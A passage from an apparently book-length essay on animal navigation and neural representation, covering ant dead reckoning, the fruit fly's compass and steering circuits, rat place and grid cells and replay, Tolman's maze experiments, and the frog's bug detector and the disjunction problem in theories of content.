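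The last column rules out the simpler explanation that the injured ants were too weak to go further and the ones on stilts were confused. After the first test the researchers put the ants back in the nest. When the same ants next walked to the feeder on their altered legs, they judged the distance home almost perfectly, because their strides were now wrong by the same amount in both directions and the errors cancelled. The ant measures the distance home in its own strides and has no independent check on their length.

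### A ring that holds a direction

The fruit fly is a less impressive navigator than the ant, but researchers can watch its neurons while it walks. The fly stands on a ball that floats on air, facing a curved screen, with its head held still. When it turns left, the picture on the screen swings right, as a distant landmark would. The neurons contain a protein that glows when they are active, and a microscope records the glow through a small opening in the head.

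Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman used this method on the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped structure in the middle of the fly's brain. According to *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex*, the neurons they recorded divide the ring into 16 wedges, and five or six neighbouring wedges were active at once. Neuroscientists call this patch of activity a bump. When the fly turned, the bump moved round the ring like a compass needle, and researchers now call these neurons compass neurons.

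When the landmark disappears, the bump stays where it was. *Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying spatial orientation in fruit flies* describes this as a short-term memory of the fly's orientation. If the fly then turns in the dark, the bump turns too, so the fly is adding up its turns as the ant adds up its steps. In *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, Daniel Turner-Evans and colleagues traced the bump's movement to a second group of neurons, which respond to how fast the fly is turning and push the bump round the ring.

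Theorists had worked out how a group of neurons could do this decades before anyone observed activity in the ring. They called their design a ring attractor. Each neuron fires most for one direction. Neurons that prefer similar directions excite one another and those that prefer different directions inhibit one another, so only one bump of activity can persist, and it sustains itself.

A ring of six neurons, with directions 60 degrees apart, is small enough to check by hand. It follows the equation that Noorman, Hulse and colleagues used in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024), with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Each neuron receives input from all six, including itself. To find the input from any one of them, multiply two-thirds of its activity by the cosine of the angle between its direction and the receiving neuron's.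 The receiving neuron also gets a constant input of 1, minus half the ring's total activity. If the sum of these inputs is negative, the neuron is silent.

Suppose the neurons for 0°, 60° and 120° have activities of 0.25, 1 and 0.75, and the other three are silent. The total is 2, half of which cancels the constant input. The neuron for 120° then receives 2/3 × (0.25 × −0.5 + 1 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1) = 0.75, which is the activity it already has. The same sum gives 0.25 and 1 for the other two active neurons, and negative numbers for the silent ones, so they stay silent. The pattern therefore reproduces itself, and it corresponds to a direction of about 76°. Activities of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 also reproduce themselves, and correspond to 60°. The outer two activities can be any pair that adds up to 1, so the ring can hold a continuous range of directions, not just six.

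The excitation has to have the right strength for this. If it is slightly too strong or too weak, the bump drifts to one of a few fixed positions. Theorists had therefore expected a small ring like the fly's to be inaccurate. Noorman and colleagues recorded from flies walking in the dark and found little drift when the flies stood still, and no sign that the bump settled in particular positions. They then proved that small rings can work as well as the one above, though noise or imprecise connections disrupt them more easily.

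Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues mapped the wiring of about 3,000 neurons in the fly's central complex, synapse by synapse (*A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, 2021). They found that the compass neurons belong to a loop like the one in the theory.

### Heading and goal

A compass shows which way you are facing, but to steer you also need to know which way you want to go. Hungry, warm flies often walk straight ahead for hundreds of body lengths, keeping the landmark at an arbitrary angle. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, looked for neurons that keep track of the chosen course. They found a bump in a nearby structure, the fan-shaped body, and it also stayed in place while the fly walked straight.

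To tell heading from goal, the researchers made the landmark jump by 90 degrees, which to the fly is as if something had suddenly turned it. Flies usually slowed down and turned back to their old course. During the two seconds the landmark stayed in its new place, the compass bump moved by about 90 degrees, while the other bump on average did not move measurably. The researchers analysed only trials in which the fly turned back, since only then could they be confident that its goal had stayed the same.

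The researchers also moved the goal bump themselves. They bred flies whose goal neurons respond to light, then shone a laser on one of two places in the fan-shaped body, about half its width apart. If the bump's position sets the course, the two places should produce courses about 180 degrees apart. The average difference was 166 degrees, and flies without the light-sensitive protein showed no such switching. The course a given place produced differed from fly to fly, which makes sense because each fly's compass has its own offset. When the landmark is straight ahead, one fly's compass bump may be at the top of the ring and another's at the bottom. Nobody could read a direction off a fly's neurons without first finding out how that fly's compass is set.

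### How the fly decides which way to turn

To turn the right way, the fly has to convert two compass directions, its heading and its goal, into "left" or "right". A group of 24 steering cells does this, 12 for each side. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the right-turning cells receive a copy of the heading rotated 67.5 degrees to the right, and the left-turning cells receive one rotated 67.5 degrees to the left. Each side adds its copy to the goal, and the fly turns toward the side with the larger result.

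If the goal is due north and the fly is facing 30 degrees to the left of it, the right-turning cells' copy of the heading points 37.5 degrees to the right of north, and the left-turning cells' copy points 97.5 degrees to the left. When the goal and a copy are drawn as arrows of length 1, their sum has length 2 × cos(half the angle between them). The sum is 2 × cos 18.75° = 1.89 for the right-turning cells and 2 × cos 48.75° = 1.32 for the left-turning cells, so the fly turns right. Once it faces north, both copies are 67.5 degrees from the goal, both sums are 1.66, and the fly stops turning.

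Neurons can add arrows because a row of neurons can carry an arrow as a wave of activity. The position of the wave's peak gives the arrow's direction, and the wave's height gives its length. If each steering cell adds its two inputs, the row carries the sum of the two arrows. Each cell must also respond disproportionately to strong input, because otherwise the wave's highs and lows would cancel and the total output of each side would be the same whatever the wave's height.

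When the fly faces due south, directly away from its goal, both copies are again equally far from the goal, so the steering cells balance and the fly could get stuck facing the wrong way. Engineers know this flaw from motors that work on the same principle. Real flies, however, turn fast in that position. Westeinde and colleagues traced the fast turning to a third set of cells, whose copy of the heading is rotated by 180 degrees. These cells are therefore most active when the fly faces away from its goal, and they speed up turning.

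Mussells Pires and colleagues found that when the steering cells on one side became more active, the fly turned to that side about a tenth of a second later. Stimulating one side made flies turn that way in 92 per cent of trials. The researchers also tested whether flies could remember a direction. Wind blew from one direction for 30 seconds, and the flies faced into it. The wind then stopped, the landmark jumped by 180 degrees, and the flies typically turned back to where the wind had come from. Some remembered all six wind directions they met. Flies with silenced compass neurons could still face into the wind while it blew, but did not keep to the direction afterwards. Flies with about ten of their 24 steering cells silent kept to roughly one direction fewer, which was about the loss the model had predicted.

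### Finding the way back to a smell

A fly in nature seldom needs to remember an arbitrary angle, but it does have to find rotting fruit. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) let flies walk on a ball in the dark in a steady wind, and added the smell of cider vinegar whenever a fly's steps would have put it inside a corridor 50 mm wide. The flies followed one edge of the corridor rather than walking up the middle, staying inside for about five seconds at a time, then leaving and coming back. Some went hundreds of millimetres into clean air before returning by a much straighter path.

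The flies could not have located the smell from the wind. In one experiment the corridor ran at 45 degrees to the wind. After a fly had followed it for ten minutes, the researchers removed the smell while the fly was outside. The fly kept walking in the direction that had previously brought it back, sometimes far past where the edge had been. Flies also did not search around the spot where they had last smelled vinegar. Unlike ants, they seem to store a direction without a distance, which is enough to follow something as changeable as a scent trail.

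The researchers also recorded from the compass and goal neurons while they shifted the corridor 20 mm away each time the fly left it. Inside the corridor, the goal bump matched the fly's heading. Outside it, the bump began to point towards the edge several seconds before the fly turned that way. When the researchers silenced either group of neurons, flies made fewer successful returns.

### Is this computation over representations?

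These signals nearly qualify as representations in the strictest of the three senses neuroscientists give the word, which requires that the animal use the state. Moving the goal bump changes the fly's course. Silencing the compass neurons stops the fly from steering by wind it remembers, though it can still respond to wind it feels.

The states can also be wrong. An ant on stilts looks for the nest 5 m beyond it, because it relies on a total that would have been right if its legs had stayed the same length. The compass bump is wrong if it drifts while the fly stands still in the dark. The goal bump resembles an instruction, which the fly can fail to carry out without the instruction being false. But a fly that heads for the edge of a vanished smell has been misled by what it stored. This is also offline use, since the smell is no longer there to guide the fly.

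There is also a good case for calling this computation. The circuit rotates arrows, adds them and compares the results, following the same steps for any heading and any goal. It can reverse an arrow too. Ishida, Sethi and colleagues (2023), in *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain*, studied cells that help convert the direction of a puff of air relative to the fly's body into a compass direction. These cells fire ordinary spikes when strongly excited, but when strongly inhibited they fire a slower kind of spike, and the wave across the group shifts by 180 degrees. We can describe both cases with the same arithmetic by treating the shift as a change in the arrow's sign, and this explains why it is useful for a cell to have two kinds of spike.

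The same description applies to circuits with different wiring. In *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits*, Mitchell and Webb (2026) derived five rules that a steering circuit of this type has to obey. They used the rules to design a deliberately irregular circuit with four compass neurons at uneven angles, five steering neurons and three goal neurons. In simulation, it followed a changing goal as the fly's circuit does. Marr had this kind of independence from hardware in mind when he separated the procedure from the machinery that carries it out.

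The fly's circuit does more than a simple steering motor, which also compares two angles but which nobody supposes can think. The circuit keeps a heading when there is nothing to measure it against, and takes its goal from something that happened earlier. It can also combine any heading with any goal, much as someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. It does this with waves of activity and has nothing like words or sentences. If this counts as thinking, it supports the claim that thinking is computation over representations, but not Fodor's claim that the representations form a language.

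### A memory to write on

In *Memory and the Computational Brain*, Gallistel and King (2009) use navigation to argue for a stronger claim, that brains must have a memory they can write to and read from, as Turing's clerk does with his tape. The ant in the example walks 3 m north and then 4 m east, so it must store the 3 in a form that a later step can find and do arithmetic with.

Neuroscientists usually say that brains store what they learn in the strengths of the connections between neurons. Gallistel and King doubt that connection strengths can hold a number in a usable form. In the past-tense network, for example, 200,000 weights jointly stored hundreds of verbs, and no single verb could be looked up on its own. *Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010) sets out the rest of their reasoning, which is that if neither neuroscience nor connectionism has room for a memory of this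 kind, the brain probably keeps it in molecules such as RNA, and neuroscientists ought to adopt a digital computational theory of the mind. *Revisiting Gallistel's conjecture* (2016) is sympathetic but admits that the molecular part is speculative, because there is no theory of how such a store inside cells would work.

In *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant* (2014), the philosopher Christopher Mole accepts that the ant needs a memory it can write to and read from, but denies that this requires an undiscovered mechanism. He points to a network model by Ulysses Bernardet, Sergi Bermúdez i Badia and Paul Verschure. It has 36 neurons for heading, one for every 10 degrees, and another neuron whose activity gives the ant's speed. Together they drive 36 columns of 100 memory neurons, one column for each heading. Whenever the ant moves in a given direction, each neuron in the matching column has a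 5 per cent chance of switching on, and once on it stays on. The number of active neurons in a column therefore records how far the ant has gone in that direction.

To read the memory, the model adds up each column and passes the totals to another 36 neurons. Each of these gets strong excitation from the column for its own direction, less from neighbouring columns, and inhibition from the opposite ones. The most active neuron gives the direction of the whole journey, and its opposite gives the way home. For a journey of 3 m north and 4 m east, the most active neuron should lie between north and east, somewhat nearer east. On the recorded paths of real ants, the model was wrong by about 20 degrees, similar to the ants' own error. Gallistel and King had criticised an older model, which represented the animal's position on a map and needed billions of connections. This model has no map and needs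 5,151 neurons and 5,187 connections.

The model's count falls short on long journeys, a weakness that Mole doesn't discuss. As a column fills up, fewer silent neurons are left to switch on. Ten signals switch on about 40 of the 100 neurons on average, but twenty switch on about 64 rather than 80. Adding neurons to each column doesn't help unless the chance of switching on also becomes smaller. Constant firing is also not a plausible way to remember anything for days, as ants do. Wehner reports that an ant that has found food in one direction sets out the same way on its next trip.

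Research on flies suggests how connections could store a direction for longer after all. Mussells Pires and colleagues found that the goal bump sometimes drifted while the fly kept to its course, so the memory of the goal probably lies somewhere else. Siliciano and colleagues propose that it lies in connections onto the columns of the fan-shaped body. When the fly crosses the edge of the smell, a neuron that responds to odour fires at the same time as the wave that carries the current heading. The connections from that neuron change strength in the pattern of the wave, which writes the heading to memory. When the neuron fires again later, the altered connections recreate the wave, which reads the stored heading back out.

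Nobody has yet seen these connections change in this way, but the flies' behaviour fits a memory that is easy to overwrite. In one test, flies followed a slanting corridor, but most lost it at a second section that slanted the other way. The researchers then gave them a single training session, in which they smelled vinegar whenever they happened to walk in the direction the second section required. After this they followed that section much better. Gallistel and King are right that an animal that navigates like this needs a memory it can write and read. Their further argument for RNA and digital symbols depends on the claim that connections can't provide such a memory, and this proposal shows how they might.

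### What a ring can prove

Many people find the fly's compass unusually convincing, partly because its neurons lie in an actual ring. Mice also have neurons that respond to the direction of the head, but they are scattered among other cells. When researchers record many of them at once, they can show mathematically that the joint activity moves round a ring, but this ring exists only in the analysis. Elber-Dorozko (2026), in *What can be inferred from a ring in the fly brain*, asks why the fly's ring should count for more, since a scattered group of neurons could do the same job.

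Elber-Dorozko's answer depends on what it means for neurons to have a function. Many philosophers and scientists say that a part's function is the role it plays in something the whole system can do. On that view the fly and mouse cases are equivalent, because the orderly arrangement of the fly's neurons adds nothing to their role. Elber-Dorozko also argues that a role cannot explain why neurons have the properties they do. It would be like saying that mercury expands when heated because people use it in thermometers. She prefers the view that a function is whatever a part did in the past that led to its selection. On this view, a history of selection for representing head direction would explain both why the fly's neurons are sensitive to direction and why they lie in order around a ring. The same explanation is less certain for the mouse, because its head-direction neurons might belong to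 a larger group that does something else, and track direction only as a by-product.

Mitchell and Webb's untidy circuit supports part of this argument. If steering doesn't need tidy wiring, then something else must explain why the fly's wiring is tidy. Selection for representing direction is one possible explanation, but there are others. Neurons that excite their neighbours need shorter connections if they lie side by side, so a ring of cells could be arranged in order just to keep the connections short, whatever the cells represented. The closed shape doesn't seem to matter much, since the ellipsoid body is not a ring in some other insects whose central complex also contains a compass. Researchers could not have learned from the ring alone that it represents direction. They learned that by turning flies around and watching the bump.

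Elber-Dorozko's choice between roles and histories also arises in theories of what makes a state about one thing rather than another, some of which appeal to natural selection. The choice matters less for deciding whether a fly or a mouse uses a signal at all. If the mouse's neurons track direction only as a by-product, changing their activity should not change the mouse's course, and an experimenter can check that without knowing the neurons' history.

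## The map in the rat's brain

An ant can use its running totals to walk straight home, and a fly can use a stored direction to get back to a smell. Neither needs to know how the places around it are arranged. An animal that did know could go around an obstacle or reach a familiar place from somewhere new. Psychologists call this knowledge a cognitive map and have argued since the 1940s about whether rats have one. Since 1971, neuroscientists have looked for it in the hippocampus, a curled structure deep in the brain that people also need for remembering events.

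### Mazes without rewards

The American psychologist Edward Tolman attacked a theory that has no map in it. In this theory, when a rat finds food at the end of a maze, the reward strengthens the connection between the look and smell of each junction and the turn the rat made there, until each junction triggers the right turn. Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence made this behaviourist account precise. Hull wanted to calculate the probability of every response from quantities such as "habit strength", according to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, and he tied each quantity to something observable. Tolman thought the theory left out the animal. *Place vs. Response Learning* repeats his joke that one should put an O for "organism" between stimulus and response and change "response" to "behaviour", which would make it the SOB theory.

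In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), Tolman collected experiments that supported his view. Hugh Blodgett had run hungry rats once a day through a maze with six junctions. Some always found food at the end. Others found none for six days and kept wandering into blind alleys. They found food on the seventh day, and on the eighth they made almost as few errors as the rats that had always found it. Tolman and Charles Honzik got the same result in a maze with 14 junctions, where one group found no food until the eleventh day. Tolman concluded that the unrewarded rats had been learning the layout all along.

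Spence and Ronald Lippitt let rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explore a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of one arm and water at the end of the other. When the rats were later made hungry, they mostly went to the food, and when made thirsty, to the water. However, rats that were thirsty during training and hungry only in the test did not head for the food. So learning without reward is real but less reliable than Tolman's summary suggests. It also did not refute behaviourism. Spence later proposed that habits form whenever a response follows a stimulus, and that food only gives the animal a reason to use them. For *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (2006), Robert Jensen reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found the claim that behaviourists had no explanation still being repeated.

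### The short cut

Tolman's most famous experiment, done with Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish in 1946, seemed harder to explain as habit. Rats learnt to cross a round table, enter an alley and follow a winding path to food. After five full runs, the experimenters blocked the alley, removed the rest of the path and attached 18 new paths radiating from the table. Path 6 led almost exactly to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36 per cent) took it, compared with about 8 per cent expected by chance.

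Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed every published version of this experiment, 47 experiments in 13 studies. Animals or people preferred the short cut in only 17 per cent of them, preferred a path next to the blocked alley in 32 per cent, and had no preference in 26 per cent. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, describes an early failure, a close copy from 1947 in which no rat took path 6, and reports finding no paper in which Tolman mentioned it.

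The original experiment was also odd. The rats took three and a half minutes on average to choose, and every rat circled the table and tried more than one path first. Six of the paths were too short because the room was too small, and rats that picked one of those got a second choice. Few rats took paths 5 and 7, which lay ten degrees to either side of the short cut and would have been nearly as good. A rat with a slightly inaccurate map should have picked them fairly often.

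Critics have usually blamed the lamp behind the food, since a rat could have walked towards it. This explanation works better for people than for rats. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, rebuilt the maze in virtual reality. With the lamp, path 6 was the most popular choice, though only a fifth of the participants took it. Without the lamp, one in 20 did. Rats, however, almost never followed the lamp when experimenters moved it.

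But an animal's choice of path may be a poor test of what it knows. Wilson and Wilson's participants could point to the goal equally well whether or not their group tended to take the short cut. Gary Muir and Jeffrey Taube recorded from rats' head-direction cells, the counterpart of the fly's compass neurons, in a small version of the maze. The cells' preferred directions shifted by less than one degree on average between training and test, but the rats chose the short cut in only one test out of 16. Their internal compass was working, but they didn't use it to choose the short cut.

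Rats can also remember a place after forming a habit that leads them elsewhere. Mark Packard and James McGaugh trained rats to run to food from one arm of a cross-shaped maze and then started them from the opposite arm. After eight days, most rats went to the place where the food had been. After 16 days, most made the turn they had practised, which took them to the wrong place. When the researchers numbed part of the caudate nucleus, a region involved in habits, the well-trained rats went to the right place again.

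Other experiments give better evidence for maps than the sunburst maze does. In Richard Morris's water maze, rats find a platform hidden under cloudy water from starting points they have never used, and damage to the hippocampus badly impairs this ability. Kim cites a 2020 study in which fruit bats flew home by straight routes that were new to them, though an unnoticed landmark might have helped them. Duvelle and Grieves still accept the cognitive map and reject only the sunburst maze, its most famous demonstration.

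Tolman may not have meant a literal map in the head. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, points out that Tolman hardly mentioned his maps again in the last 12 years of his career, and that the 1948 article ends by blaming war and racism on maps that are too narrow. Delmore takes the map to be a metaphor for the causes of behaviour. I find this hard to square with Tolman's statement that "something like a field map" gets established in the rat's brain, but John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, who revived the idea in 1978, also read him as speaking in metaphors. They meant their own map literally, and by then O'Keefe had found place cells.

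### Place cells and grid cells

In *The hippocampus as a spatial map* (1971), O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described cells in freely moving rats that fired when the rat was in one part of a platform. The evidence was thin, because the claim rested on only eight of the 76 cells or small groups of cells they had recorded. According to *The human hippocampus beyond the cognitive map*, four of the eight fired only if the rat was also moderately aroused and received a suitable stimulus, such as a firm hold. Many laboratories have since found such place cells under much better conditions. The region where a cell fires is its place field, and in open spaces the cell fires there whichever way the rat is facing.

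Neighbouring place cells do not have neighbouring fields, so the hippocampus does not contain a small picture of the room. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* uses "map" more abstractly, to mean a correspondence between neural activity and the world that lets operations on the activity yield conclusions about the world, such as the shortest way from A to B. Craik had required much the same of his small-scale model.

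In 2005, Torkel Hafting, Marianne Fyhn and colleagues, working with May-Britt and Edvard Moser, reported a stranger kind of cell in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input (*Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*). A grid cell fires at many spots, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. In the example Redish gives in *Through the Grid, a Window on Cognition*, the spots are about 50 cm apart. Nothing on the floor marks them, so the regularity must come from the brain, and most theorists connect it with path integration.

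Grid cells with different spacings can together indicate a rat's position better than a single cell can. Suppose that, along a straight track, the firing pattern of one group of cells repeats every 30 cm and that of another every 50 cm. If the first group's activity shows that the rat is 20 cm into a cycle, the rat could be at 20, 50, 80, 110 or 140 cm. If the second group's activity shows that it is 30 cm into a cycle, it could be at 30, 80 or 130 cm. Only 80 cm fits both, and the combination does not recur for another 150 cm.

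Bayes' rule gives a rat's probable position from the firing of its place cells. A simple case has three cells, one each for the start, middle and end of a track. In a quarter of a second, each cell fires four spikes on average when the rat is at that cell's place and one when the rat is anywhere else. If spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, as is usually assumed, each spike makes that cell's place four times as probable relative to the others. If the middle cell fires twice, the end cell once and the start cell not at all, the weights for those places are 16, 4 and 1. The rat then has a 76 per cent chance (16 ÷ 21) of being in the middle and a 19 per cent chance of being at the end. In 1993 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded 73 to 148 cells at once and could follow a rat's movements from the spikes alone.

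### Places where the rat is not

The calculation always yields a place, but sometimes the rat is somewhere else. These mismatches bear on whether the cells do more than register the rat's surroundings. Baker and colleagues note that the loosest use of "represents", to mean carrying information, has trouble with imagination, because there is nothing in the world for the state to vary with. It has the same trouble with a cell that fires for the far end of a maze while the rat sits at the near end.

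In 2007 Adam Johnson and Redish reported that when a rat hesitated at a fork, looking one way and then the other, the decoded position ran ahead of the animal, down one arm and then the other. In 2020 Kenneth Kay, Loren Frank and colleagues found that, as rats approached a fork, the cells could switch between representing the two arms about eight times a second.

Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster looked for something closer to a plan. They put rats in an arena two metres square with 36 small wells in the floor. Each day one well was "home" and regularly held chocolate, and between visits to it the rats had to find chocolate in a random well. Just before a rat set off for home, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path from its current position to the home well, and the sequence predicted the route it took. This held even when the rat had never made that particular trip.

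Similar sequences occur in sleep. Wilson and McNaughton found in 1994 that place cells that fired together on a track tended to fire together again in the sleep that followed, and Albert Lee and Wilson later found whole runs replayed in order, about 20 times faster. These replays accompany brief electrical ripples in the hippocampus, so researchers can detect a ripple and cut it short with electrical stimulation. In 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted ripples in sleeping rats, which then learnt a maze more slowly than rats stimulated just after ripples. In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues interrupted ripples in waking rats. The rats got worse at choosing an arm of the maze based on where they had just been, but not at returning to the middle.

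In 2010 Anoopum Gupta, Redish and colleagues found that replay can include paths the rats had never run, put together from pieces they had run. Replay may therefore trace a short cut even in a rat that seldom takes one. In 2022 John Widloski and Foster found that, in an arena with movable barriers, replayed paths went round the barriers in their current positions.

The evidence that these replays are planning is mixed. In 2021 Anna Gillespie and colleagues, using a maze with eight arms, found that replay favoured places where the rat had found food and places it had not visited lately, but did little to predict which arm it would choose next. That seems to fit maintaining memories better than planning. In 2025 Caitlin Mallory, Widloski and Foster reported that for about three seconds after a rat stops, replays avoid the path it has just taken. A model in which neurons become less excitable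 after firing explains this without any goal. The resulting replays could still be useful for planning, because a rat that has just arrived somewhere usually needs to go somewhere else. But a sequence that points forward is weaker evidence of planning than it seemed in 2013.

In a 2023 study, Chongxi Lai, Albert Lee and colleagues put rats in a virtual arena and moved each rat's position on the screen to wherever its place cells indicated. The rats learnt to reach goals this way, and could also move an object to a goal and hold it there. This shows that rats can activate the place cells for a distant location in pursuit of a goal. The apparatus gave them constant feedback, so the study doesn't show what rats do without it.

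### Switching on a place

The recordings could not show whether the rest of the brain uses place cells as signs of places. In 2020 Nick Robinson, Michael Häusser and colleagues tested this by switching on chosen cells. Mice with their heads held still ran on a treadmill through a virtual corridor and learnt to lick for a reward at a certain point. The researchers watched cells in the hippocampus light up as they became active and picked out those whose fields lay near the reward. On later runs, they used a laser to activate just those cells before the mouse reached the reward. The mice licked too early, as if they had arrived. Activating cells for the start of the corridor did not have this effect, and if anything made the mice run on past the reward.

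The comparison with the start cells is important because stimulating the hippocampus might make a mouse lick for many reasons. Here the effect depended on which place the cells represented, and activating a small number of them was enough. By Baker and colleagues' strictest standard, this is a representation that the animal uses, and the experimenters had made it wrong. But they induced a mistake only about the present, since they activated the cells for one place together and did not activate cells in a sequence to see whether the mouse would follow it.

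An earlier experiment comes closer to showing offline use. In 2015 Gaetan de Lavilléon, Karim Benchenane and colleagues recorded from a place cell while a mouse explored. When the mouse later slept, they stimulated a reward pathway in its brain each time the cell fired. On waking, the mouse went straight to the cell's place field and stayed around it, though it had never been rewarded there.

### Map, graph or memory of sequences

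Suppose B is 3 m north of A, and C is 4 m east of B. An animal with a true map, which holds distances and angles in a single frame, can work out that C is 5 m from A and head straight for it across ground it has never crossed. An animal with a graph knows only which places connect and perhaps how long each link is, so it goes from A to C by way of B and walks 7 m. Planning on a graph means searching for a chain of links, much as the Logic Theorist searched for a chain of proof steps. On a third reading, the hippocampus stores the order of experiences of any kind, and places stand out in rat experiments because they are most of what a rat in a box experiences.

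O'Keefe and Nadel argued that the rat's brain holds a true map, and grid cells, which fire at points forming a regular lattice across the floor, seemed to supply its measure of distance. But in a maze folded into parallel corridors, the lattice breaks into pieces that repeat from corridor to corridor. In 2025 Jing-Jie Peng, Kevin Allen and colleagues recorded from mice that left home in the dark, found a lever somewhere in an arena, pressed it and returned. The lattice shifted to line up with the lever instead of staying fixed to the arena. The direction it implied also drifted, and the drift predicted the mistakes the mice made on the way home. The mice seem to rely on the signal even when it is wrong, but it is not a single map of the whole arena.

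People do not always have a true map either. In 2017 William Warren and colleagues built a virtual maze with hidden "wormholes" that moved walkers to another part of the maze and turned them round. No flat map can fit this maze. People learnt it without noticing anything wrong, and when they took short cuts, they headed for where the wormholes would have put the goal.

The third reading draws on cases of epilepsy surgery. *The 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* reports that patients had profound amnesia, not just a poor sense of direction, after surgeons removed the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides. In rats, too, hippocampal cells respond to more than place. When Dmitriy Aronov, David Tank and colleagues had rats change the pitch of a tone with a joystick, some of these cells fired at particular pitches, as place cells do at particular places. In 2025 Weinan Sun, Nelson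 Spruston and colleagues followed thousands of cells for weeks while mice learnt two virtual corridors that looked the same in parts but had rewards at different points. At first the cells responded alike in the matching stretches, but with learning each stretch came to have its own pattern. A model that infers hidden states from the order of events reproduced the change.

I think a graph fits most of this evidence best, if its links carry rough distances and directions and its nodes can be situations as well as places. It explains why rats in the sunburst maze stay near the route they know. Letting nodes be situations also helps with Sun's corridors, which are hard to fit on a map of locations alone. The bats are the main difficulty, because flying straight over new ground takes more than links. On all three readings, the animal has an inner model that it can use when the thing modelled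 is absent, but the readings differ over what the model contains.

### What "represents" does for researchers

Some philosophers think scientists describe cells as representing things only for convenience, once they have described the mechanism. William Bechtel (2014) argues in *Investigating neural representations* that the idea of representation comes first. Once researchers had decided that place cells represent location, they had to ask where the cells got the information and what other cells did with it, and those questions led them to the other kinds of spatial cell. In 1996, for instance, O'Keefe and Neil Burgess lengthened the walls of a rat's box and saw place fields stretch or split in two. To explain this, modellers proposed cells that fire when a wall lies at a certain distance from the rat. Colin Lever and colleagues found such cells in 2009.

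Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, accepts that the notion of neural representation is useful but thinks that philosophers need not ask whether brains really have representations. Researchers understand the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the movements of the sun and moon, by describing its gears in terms of the sky. This description works whether or not the gears represent anything in a philosopher's strict sense. Likewise, researchers who think of place cells as standing for places are using the layout of the room as a model of how the cells affect one another.

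Richmond is right that a fruitful description need not be literally true, so Bechtel's history shows that neuroscientists are committed to representations, but not that rats have them. The comparison with the gears is limited, however, because an astronomer has to interpret the dial reading as a fact about the moon, and de Lavilléon's sleeping mice had no such interpreter. The researchers rewarded the firing of a cell, not a visit to the place where it normally fires. The mice could have walked to that place only if the rest of their brains already used the cell's firing as a sign of it.

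## The frog's bug detector: what makes an inner state about something

The sleeping mice's brains used a place cell's firing as a sign of a place. This doesn't explain why the firing was a sign of that place rather than of how the walls look from there. Since the 1980s, philosophers have argued about questions like this using a simpler animal, a frog that snaps at flies and at almost anything else small and moving. A theory of content should explain what the frog's inner state is about, and therefore whether the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at something other than a fly.

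### Magnets on a metal dome

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts reported signals they had recorded in the frog's optic nerve. McCulloch and Pitts had compared neurons to logical switches in 1943. Earlier researchers had tested the frog's retina with small spots of light, assuming that the eye sends the brain a rough copy of the image. This team wanted to show frogs the sort of thing they eat or flee from. They laid each frog on a cork platform under a damp cloth to keep it still, and put an aluminium dome 14 inches across in front of its eye. Small magnets held objects to the inside of the dome, and the researchers moved them with a larger magnet outside while an electrode recorded the activity of single nerve fibres.

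Lettvin and his colleagues found four main kinds of fibre. Three respond respectively to sharp edges, moving edges and dimming. The fourth kind, which made the study famous, responds to small dark objects. Such a fibre fired when a dark disc up to about 3 degrees wide entered its part of the visual field, and kept firing if the disc stopped there. The straight edge of a large dark square had no effect, though a corner did. The fibre did not respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. A fly-sized object moving across the photograph made it fire strongly, but the same object fixed to the photograph and moving with it did not. The researchers were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

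This experiment did not show that the firing makes a frog snap, because the frogs were lying still. The researchers knew from watching frogs that a frog will starve among motionless food but leap at any small moving object. Philosophers usually combine the two findings and describe a single cell that fires for small, dark, moving things and sends out the tongue. Real frogs and toads are more complicated. Toads, for example, hunt a strip that moves lengthways, as a worm does, but not the same strip moving sideways. The simplification does little harm here, because some state must set off the snap, and we can ask what that state is about.

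Suppose someone flicks a lead pellet past the frog, and the frog snaps at it. The frog has misrepresented the pellet if the cell's firing stands for a fly, or for food. But if the firing stands for something small, dark and moving, the frog has represented the pellet correctly, even though the pellet isn't food.

### Whatever makes the cell fire

The simplest answer is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that on this view a state could never be mistaken. Flies make the cell fire, but so do pellets and discs on magnets, so the firing would have to mean "fly or pellet or disc". Anything else that fooled the frog would also become part of the meaning, and so would not count as an error. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because logicians call a statement built with "or" a disjunction.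 The problem also affects thoughts that involve no error. A friend's talk about a childhood dog may remind you of your childhood cat, but your thought is about the cat, not the talk of dogs.

One repair is to say that the state is about only what causes it in good conditions. But it's hard to say which conditions are good for a frog without first deciding what its cell is supposed to detect. A pond full of pellets counts as bad conditions if the cell is supposed to detect flies, but not if it is supposed to detect small dark moving things.

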